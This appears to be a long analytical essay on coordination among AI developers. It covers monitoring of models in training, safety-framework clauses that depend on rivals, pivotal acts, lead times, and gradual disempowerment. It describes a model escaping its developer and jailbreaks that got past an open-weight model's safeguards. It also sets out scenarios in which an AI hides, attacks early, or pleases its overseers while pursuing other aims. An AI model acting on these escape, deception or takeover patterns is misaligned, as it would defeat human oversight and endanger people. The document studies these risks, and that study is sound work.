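Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had for some time monitored its models during training, but only in the work it considered riskiest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the model that escaped was not monitored because OpenAI had underestimated it. So even a developer that had helped to develop the method left a gap in its monitoring until something went visibly wrong.

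Under the new arrangement, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this overhead falls on internal research.

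As a rough estimate, 12 months of work would take 14.4 months if monitoring added 20% to all costs, the budget were fixed, and progress depended only on computing power. It would take 13.2 months if only half of the work were monitored. That delay of 1.2 to 2.4 months is a large part of the four to seven months by which AISI found open-weight models trailing in hacking. A developer with a bigger lead or a growing budget would be less affected.

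Besides the monitoring, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept many other jobs waiting for more secure facilities. But it could put idle hardware to other uses, so the company lost less than the delay to one model suggests. In the week after it restricted Astra, a model with possibly critical hacking ability, the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% while the share for others rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

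### Clauses that depend on rivals

A company that adopts a safeguard may later drop it because a rival has none. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all said in writing how their rivals' conduct could affect their own safeguards.

OpenAI added its clause in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied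 the existing framework.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) states that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When the company judges whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are as capable and have few safeguards, it writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also judge its protection against model theft adequate if this matches what other developers apply to similar models. The same security comparison applies to models that could automate AI research, where misalignment is a main concern, but the framework does not list rivals' safeguards among the considerations for deploying them.

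Anthropic changed its position most. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest on Anthropic's website on 2 December, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

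An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in certain circumstances:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
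- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could apply at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The list omits the case that matters most to the argument about holdouts, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. It explained that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, and its November pause on releases went beyond what the appendix required. The clauses are evidence of which safeguards the companies think they could keep in a closer race, but they do not yet show that any of the three would lower a safeguard in practice.

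### How low must the tax be?

A developer acting in its own interest adopts a method if

cost to the developer < value to the developer

The value of an alignment method to a developer includes extra sales, accidents avoided, easier recruitment and the developer's own share of the reduction in global risk, but not the benefit to everybody else. A rule is unnecessary only if this value exceeds the alignment tax for every developer able to cause a catastrophe, so a low average tax is not enough.

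Suppose an alignment method costs 5% of revenue. It might increase revenue by 8% for a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but by only 1% for a company whose customers want cheap models with few restrictions. The first company would adopt the method, but the second wouldn't until research cut the cost below 1%. Reducing it from 5% to 2% wouldn't change the second company's decision.

OpenAI's monitoring suggests that a rich leading developer will accept a tax of about 20% on part of its computing power, at least after a frightening incident. A developer trying to catch up has less time and money, so it will probably adopt a method only if the tax is close to zero or, as with training from human feedback, negative. An open-weight developer also needs a method that still works after strangers have modified the model. Customers give developers almost no reason to fix a fault that is hidden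 or very rare, so even a small tax can deter a developer that doesn't already fear the fault. A method for fixing such faults would probably spread without a rule only if it also gave developers something they already wanted, such as fewer visible mistakes.

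## Could one careful developer protect everyone?

Even if some developers never adopt alignment methods, one that does might be able to stop the others' dangerous systems or protect the world from them. Premise 4 of the argument would then be false, and alignment research could prevent a catastrophe without every developer adopting its methods.

Karnofsky compared AI development to racing through a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the racers. A developer that hurries may set off a mine itself, while one that goes slowly may let a less careful developer get ahead. He hoped that cautious developers and governments would together always be strong enough to "contain" the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. The cautious side would probably need powerful AI of its own, because if it stayed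 out of the race, incautious developers would have the strongest systems.

### A pivotal act

The most drastic way to stop other developers is what Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* calls a "pivotal act", a single large task such as burning every graphics processor. People can't stop all rival projects today, so an AI that did so would have to do things its makers could not work out themselves. Yudkowsky would consider the AGI aligned enough if it completed the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

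Destroying the hardware once would not be enough. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a forum essay, suggests that the plan implicitly includes suppressing humanity forever, since people could otherwise build new processors. A commenter on Critch's *Pivotal act intentions* thought the developer would probably have to become the government, take over existing governments or persuade them to go along. The commenter doubted that an AI able to do this safely would be much easier to build than a fully friendly one. If that doubt is right, the plan loses much of its appeal, which was that a developer could align an AI for one task without solving the whole alignment problem. If the AI works by persuading governments, the result is still a global regime.

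In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd considered what would happen if AI improved fairly gradually. An early AGI could not build tiny robots to melt processors, so its developer would have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war. Herd at first thought the people in charge might not dare to try. After discussing the essay with readers, he concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably try something like this despite the risk.

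### Defending the world

Karnofsky put more weight on what he called "defensive deployment". A careful developer would release its AI once it was confident the AI was safe, and people would use it to make the world harder to attack. They could find and repair security holes before a dangerous AI of similar ability exploited them. Governments could use safe AI to look for dangerous projects. It would also be harder for a rogue AI to make money or gain allies if it had to compete with equally capable safe systems.

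Biosecurity would be part of the defence. In Yudkowsky's usual example of how an AI could kill everyone, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the products. Companies could make this harder by screening their orders carefully. But Yudkowsky offered the example as a minimum, and would expect a superintelligence to find a better method.

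Anthropic tried something like defensive deployment in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that developers fixed more security bugs in the Firefox browser in April than in all of 2025.

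About five months after the announcement, Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic was judging its own programme and a competitor's model, but the case still shows a developer using a lead of a few months to help others prepare. They were preparing for criminals and spies with a better tool, which is a much smaller danger than an AI trying to take over the world.

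### Using the lead to win an agreement

A leading developer could also use its position to persuade others to accept limits. Critch thought a company would probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation, so the company would not have to stop its rivals by force.

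In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei was fairly sceptical about an agreement between the United States and China. He thought only a truly convincing demonstration that AI threatened civilisation might change the two governments' behaviour, and he told people who wanted a pause to produce that evidence first. The leading developer is well placed to help produce it, because it sees the most capable models first.

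Anthropic argues in *2028* that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large advantage. The reverse is also plausible, since a government that is far behind may see a proposed limit as a way to keep it behind. Herd hoped that the first people to control a superhuman AGI would declare a worldwide moratorium, promise in return to share the benefits of their AI broadly, and use the AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible.

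This plan ends in a global regime, so it is compatible with the view that only such a regime can prevent a catastrophe. It contradicts the stronger claim that alignment research is worth nothing until a regime exists, because under the plan aligned AI helps to create one.

### How long must the lead be?

Suppose the leading developer is now able to build AI that would be dangerous if unaligned. It must first align the AI and then use it to build defences, and it must finish before a careless developer reaches the same level. With everything in months, the condition is

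alignment tax + time to build defences < lead

The lead that matters is the careful developer's lead over the most advanced careless one, which may not be in second place. If the second and third developers are also careful, they can help with the defences.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be ahead. That would leave eighteen months for defences. If the two countries were evenly matched, Americans would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them.

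The table applies the condition to several leads. Only the first two figures in the first row are Amodei's, and the time for defences is invented.

| Lead | Alignment tax | Time to build defences | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | −6 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | −15 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 | −10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a developer with a three-month lead spent six months on safety work, it would be three months behind schedule before it started on defences. Research that cut the alignment tax to one month would help, but the developer would still have less than two months to protect the world. By the rough estimate given earlier, the extra computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring might by itself cause one to two months of delay a year.

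Adding the two times together somewhat overstates the lead a developer needs. A developer can start on defences with weaker models while it is still aligning its strongest one, as Anthropic's partners did when they repaired software. If all the work could go on at once, the total in the first row would fall from 18 months to the 12 needed for defences, which is still far longer than a three-month lead.

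Amodei's example also concerns a country's lead, not a single company's. He pointed out that one law can bind all American companies, but he saw no such mechanism between the United States and China. So his plan includes partial governance. Careful American companies would not need to outrun careless ones, because the same law would bind them all.

Amodei proposed export controls on chips to lengthen the lead. A country can get further ahead by going faster, but then it has less time to be careful. Holding back its rival avoids some of that trade-off. He said this was his best guess and that it might be futile.

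### How long are the leads now?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are useful here because a capable open-weight model can create new holdouts.

Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

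The gap in hacking ability is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates it at six to seven months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (released in March), which scored 157, and GPT-5.5 (released in April), which scored 162. The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

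Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI averaged the gap in general ability since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Source | What was compared | Gap |
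|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

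The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some models do well on the public ones partly because their developers trained them on similar questions. The gap may also be bigger in practical work. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

These estimates exclude unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* warns that the true gap is probably larger whenever closed developers hold back better models. A leader could use such a model to build defences before anyone outside knew how capable it was. But followers have private models too. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before it published the weights, and Anthropic reports that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models closed.

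The estimates also don't measure how far a careful company is ahead of a careless one that also keeps its models closed. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google DeepMind's scored 166. The average gap between open-weight and closed models was 8 points, or about four months, so a 3-point gap would be roughly six weeks. If one of these three companies were the careless one, the other two would have almost no time to prepare.

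### What shortens a lead

In *2028*, Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close by distilling American models and exploiting gaps in export controls. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by addressing both, compared with "at least several months" in May 2026. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies.

Copying could have a large effect on the lead condition. If it let a follower cover in two months what had taken the leader three, a 24-month lead would last only 16 months. The 18 months of work in the first row of the table would then finish two months after the lead ended.

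Amodei estimated in 2025 that the cost of producing a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $63 million two years later. Many more organisations could afford it, so the defences would have to work against a growing number of developers. Export controls would slow this mainly in China. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States.

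Some evidence suggests that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in under a year. However, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap in hacking ability has stayed roughly the same since July. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June.

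A lead of the same length may also become more valuable. Anthropic expects AI to do more and more of the research on its successors, so a few months' lead could eventually mean a very large difference in ability. This would help the leading developer design defences, but would do less to speed up the people who must install software updates, build vaccine factories or pass laws.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

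If attack is much easier than defence, no realistic lead will be long enough for a purely defensive plan. In software, defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own code, a careful developer can give them the best AI first, and a properly repaired flaw stays repaired. But attackers need to find only one remaining flaw.

Fixing a flaw can help attackers. A published fix shows where the flaw was, but users remain exposed until they receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether an AI could take advantage of this delay. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped, and produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. The time needed to build defences therefore includes the time fixes take to reach users.

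Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the strain this puts on defenders. In October 2026, people disclosed so many serious vulnerabilities that the month became known as "Black October". Lambert took the heavy load on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. But he expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. AI would produce a temporary surge like this if it exposed old flaws faster than people could fix them, and the surge doesn't yet show whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the end.

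Defending software successfully would not be enough, because an attacker can choose another method. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre argued that a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary only if attack is easier than defence or the more intelligent side has a decisive advantage, and only if the attacker can also prepare with few resources or in secret. If defence were easier, building defences would make at least as much sense as striking first. Tyre still thought the conditions would probably hold, because a hostile AI would look for a weapon that met them.

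Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, which *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* summarises. Byrnes focused on a misaligned AGI launching an all-out attack before people have strengthened society and its computer networks, especially an attack that sets off a full nuclear war. A defender has to keep people alive, whereas a misaligned AI may not care if they die. Herd thought this scenario less likely because he expected the first AGIs mostly to follow instructions.

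Protection against such an attack would depend partly on how well governments secure their nuclear command systems. Hospitals, power companies and laboratories would have to strengthen their own systems too. A single developer could supply the tools, but it would need a good deal of cooperation to defend the world, though not necessarily a treaty.

The first attacks may come from AI that is too weak to succeed, and people could learn from these failures and improve their defences. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a misaligned model that expects its developer to replace it within months may prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. The model would not attack early if it cared only about its successors winning, or if it could hide until its chances were better.

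### Objections to acting alone

Critch objected to pivotal acts even though he agreed that uncontrolled AGI projects could cause extinction. He accepted that humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he opposed AI companies planning to do it themselves by invading other people's property or threatening them. A company with such a plan would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and these employees might come to distrust one another too. Once the company had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

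Several readers replied that Critch was too optimistic about the alternative. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. On this view, supporters of a pivotal act understand its dangers but think regulation is even less likely to work. Another reader questioned whether anyone needed to shut down rival projects, since the leading developer might instead make people more resilient to attack.

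Concentrated power is another danger. A developer able to prevent everyone else from building AGI could probably force them to do other things. Some supporters would accept worldwide surveillance of AI development if the alternative were extinction. Critics answer that such surveillance could lead to a permanent dictatorship. A developer could reduce this danger by handing control to an accountable public body, but people would have to trust the developer to do so after it had become powerful enough to refuse.

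Even an honest developer may misjudge how safe its own systems are. Karnofsky warned that each developer could easily believe that its systems were safer than everyone else's and that it should therefore go ahead. DeepMind's chief executive reasons this way in the hypothetical scenario with Microsoft.

A plan to shut down rivals also gives them a reason to attack first. Critch expected rivals to fear for their property and physical safety, and to take more risks to avoid losing. A nuclear-armed rival might sabotage the leader's project before the leader could finish its AI, which would make the lead shorter than any benchmark suggested.

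Defensive work is less provocative, but a rival may not see it as defensive. Anthropic's *2028* reports that after the company introduced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". Repairing flaws in widely used software protects people in China as well as in the United States, but a rival still has reason for alarm, because the developer that found those flaws could use the same model to find others and keep them secret.

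## If every developer had aligned AI, would coordination still matter?

If researchers find an alignment method that works and every developer applies it, premise 2 of the argument is false because no holdout remains. Nobody then has to stop an AI that has escaped its makers' control. But people could still use obedient AI against one another. Some researchers also think people could lose control of an economy full of obedient AI without anyone intending it.

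### Aligned to instructions or to good values?

The remaining danger depends on whether the systems are aligned to their owners' instructions or to good values. An AI with good values would refuse to help with a war of conquest. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd expected the first AGIs to follow instructions, because he thought that people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of everyone else's. He also thought that obedience was easier to achieve and would let developers correct mistakes along the way.

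One commenter replied that if developers had really solved how to make AI follow instructions, somebody could simply tell it to do the right thing. Herd answered that this person would have to specify whom it should be right for, and that an early AGI wouldn't know whether a risky attempt to stop rival projects was the right thing to do.

Another commenter saw dangers in trying to give AI good values. People disagree about which values are good, and if they gave a very powerful AI the wrong ones, they might be unable to correct it. An AI that sabotaged dangerous projects to save a public that didn't believe in the danger could also become "the most hated thing on the planet".

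AIs would also have to keep their good values. People can retrain open-weight models, so somebody could turn a model with good values into one that only obeys. Keeping every powerful AI good would therefore probably require limits on who may release or modify one, which is a form of coordination.

### Herd's argument

Herd's reasoning about obedient AI has five steps:

1. The first AGIs follow the orders of whoever controls them.
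2. AI improves gradually, so the first AGI can't easily stop rival projects, and the people in charge of it may not dare to try.
3. More and more people and governments gain control of AGIs that can improve themselves.
4. One of them orders an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, make itself more intelligent, and develop weapons until it has one that will work.
5. Whoever does this first probably wins, so everyone has a reason to strike before the others do.

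Herd compared this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players who play only once. In a repeated game, players can punish someone who defects, but here nobody could punish the winner. Herd feared that the most ruthless person would move first, because others would hesitate to risk mass destruction. The result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship, even if every AI did what its owner wanted.

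The number of holders matters a great deal. Herd noted that the world has so far survived nuclear weapons with only nine countries holding them. After discussing the essay with readers, he thought that people could survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely. To illustrate, suppose that each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of launching an attack that succeeds, and that the chances are independent. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one such attack in *t* years is

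1 − 0.999ⁿᵗ

| Holders | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 9 | 9% | 59% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, but in this model, making each holder ten times less likely to attack reduces the risk almost exactly as much as cutting the number of holders to a tenth. Governments can try to make attacks less likely through deterrence and bargaining, which work best on holders that are easy to identify and want to survive. Most governments fit that description better than a terrorist or an angry teenager does.

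### Replies to Herd

One commenter found a conflict between steps 2 and 5. If the first attack wins, stopping all rival projects can't be very hard, and the first developer could do it. If it is hard, an attacker couldn't stop new rivals from appearing either. Herd replied that a successful attack could still be bloody, so a decent developer might put it off until a worse one acted. This resolves the conflict, but the argument then depends on who is willing to act, which is harder to predict than what the technology allows.

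Another reader questioned whether attack has the advantage, arguing that if one AGI can multiply its factories, so can everyone else's, and the defenders would start with far more resources. Herd answered that the worst people would be the first to expand without restraint, and that releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something to withstand it. He conceded that the real balance between attack and defence was unknown. A third reader pointed out that nuclear and biological weapons already favour attackers, yet the world has survived them. Herd thought AGI might differ because it could allow victory without mutual destruction and could spread much more widely.

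The reply that relies most on alignment is that every side would have superhuman advice. If striking first was likely to end in disaster and a cooperative deal would leave most parties better off, the AIs would presumably tell their owners so. Herd agreed but wasn't sure such a deal would exist. He was more hopeful about a plan to share the wealth from AI widely, which would reduce the temptation to strike. He thought the plan might stabilise relations among a few holders of AI, who could then stop others from joining them, but would not restrain people who attack for irrational reasons.

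These replies weaken the prediction of disaster more if AGI has a few holders than if it has thousands. Herd's later policy advice focuses on the number of holders. In a draft comment to the White House's science office, posted in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he hoped that the US government would see AGI's importance for national security and slow its spread. He thought it might do this with China or, less plausibly, alone.

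### An economy that nobody controls

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch described how humanity could die out without anyone intending it. In his main story, software that can manage a company spreads through nearly every industry, because companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another until they need nothing from companies outside their network. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators find it hard to show that anyone has suffered harm. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Industry then gradually uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

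Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up, and it ended the same way each time. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. Competition drives the process in these stories, so aligning or shutting down a single company's AI might not stop it, and national regulation might not either. In one version, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

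Christiano didn't see how this could happen if the companies' AI was aligned. In the comments, he asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen were running out, he argued, the AI should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He thought the systems in the story were misaligned, since in the end they no longer benefited even the shareholders.

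Critch replied that the board would already have told its AI to stop checking in, because the meetings made the company slower than its rivals. Every board would want the others to stop running their companies this way, but the boards would fail to agree to stop. He saw alignment as a matter of degree and thought each board would accept a little less of it in order to compete. Christiano saw an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants as a standard example of misalignment. By his definition, a complete solution to alignment would prevent this scenario.

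They also disagreed about how much a company or country loses by looking after people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is just under a third.) Taxes could easily make up for such a slow decline. Critch expected ruthless competitors to gain a larger advantage early on, and thought that small advantages would add up before regulators noticed. He estimated a 10% or greater chance that a race of this kind between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single AI power.

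Another participant thought governments would step in. If their AI didn't lie to them, the leaders of the United States and China would learn that an unregulated race was about to kill them. A bargain would be feasible because so few countries lead in AI. The participant added that it could become infeasible if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. Wide access to powerful AI would undermine both this reply to Critch and the more hopeful replies to Herd.

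Critch's post also describes a "flash war". Two countries each use AI to detect attacks and retaliate with everything they have, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In his second version, people make the final decision, but the faulty system gives them false information and the war still happens. The AI could be perfectly loyal, since a loyal system can still make mistakes. One participant objected that an AI good enough for the job would forecast the danger and warn its owners. Another answered that leaders might trust it too much because it had done well at other tasks.

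### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and others (2025), applies similar reasoning to governments and culture as well as companies. It argues that large institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers can't ignore them for long. If AI does most of the work and runs the police and the army, the government loses much of its reason to listen. The paper compares this to countries that depend less on their citizens' taxes because they have oil revenue. Elections might continue while AI drafted and carried out laws that few voters or politicians understood.

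Solving one of these problems could make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost a job, people would have an income but would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI may own. Such limits cost money, so a country that adopted them alone might fall behind those that didn't. The researchers therefore think success depends on international coordination, and even then they expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps.

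In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he described as rough notes, Tom Davidson doubted that humans as a whole would gradually lose power unless AI was misaligned. He argued that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and machines, and aligned AI could invest for them. Governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. He accepted that ordinary citizens might lose their influence, but thought that power would then pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. He saw little reason for this group to lose power too, since its members would be few enough to coordinate and truthful AI would warn them of the risk. He guessed that all humans losing power despite aligned AI was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

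One of the paper's authors replied that people can keep formal power but lose real control. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has little say over them. AI that is loyal to a ministry or a corporation might leave the head of that institution with similarly little say. A reader answered that British kings didn't lose power smoothly, since one was beheaded and another overthrown. People who saw themselves losing power to AI would probably also fight to keep it.

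It is also uncertain whether better advice makes bargaining easier. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's authors imagined several local governments in an arms race, each with an AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to make binding threats first. Weaker parties might also reject a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless. The author did not know whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together, and considered this the crux.

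Otto Barten argues that solving technical alignment could make a gradual loss of control more likely. He reasons that nobody would put an AI in a powerful position unless it reliably did what someone wanted, so making it reliable removes an obstacle. This assumes that people wait for reliability, but they adopted chatbots that still invented facts. If competition would lead people to hand over power anyway, handing it to a reliable system is safer.

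### Which dangers need a global regime?

The case for a global regime is strongest if thousands of people could obtain AI capable of a decisive attack. One country that let anyone have it would endanger all the others, however well they governed themselves. This argument depends on attack being easier than defence. If ordinary defences could stop such attacks, governments could treat misuse of AI as a crime, as they do with misuse of most dangerous tools.

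If only a few governments hold such AI, deterrence and bargaining among them may be enough. A flash war is also mainly a danger between rivals that have automated their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't need a worldwide treaty to set up their 1963 hotline, which was meant to reduce the risk of accidental war. Such a bargain still requires coordination, and by Herd's reasoning it would have to include a way to keep the number of holders small.

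Ordinary law can do more about automated companies, because a country can bind every company within its borders. If it requires all directors to keep checking what their AI is doing, no company loses ground to a domestic rival by checking. Regulators have begun to study how AI systems affect one another. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), a report on the website of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, treats failures in the interaction between AI agents as a separate subject. National law would no longer be enough if companies moved to countries with looser rules. The largest economies would then need a common minimum standard, but they could probably tolerate a few small countries that ignored it, since one badly regulated company would not by itself end human control of the economy.

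Preventing a small group from taking power from everyone else is primarily a domestic task, carried out through each country's constitution, courts and tax system. Military competition could make it an international problem, because a government that kept people in charge of its army might fear a faster, fully automated rival. Davidson thought work on gradual disempowerment could wait until the problem was easier to understand and AI could help, but he thought preventing people from using AI to stage a coup was urgent. Even if power shifts gradually, citizens can insist on legal protections more easily while governments still need their work and taxes.

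## What do models of a race say about safety research?

Research that makes AI safer could make a race less dangerous, or developers could use up the gain by going faster. Economists and other researchers have studied this with mathematical models in which each developer chooses the speed or level of safety that serves it best, given what its rivals do. These models show what would have to be true for safety research to help without coordination, but they can't predict what real companies will do.

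### Safety as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety matters, so a careless team that loses does no harm. This assumption is more optimistic than the weakest-link argument.

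A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, who wins depends much more on capability than on risk-taking.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, even its own. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/*μ* for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

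*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three states of knowledge, with *μ* = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
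| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity never makes a disaster more likely, and fewer teams usually make it less likely. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, partly because a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety.

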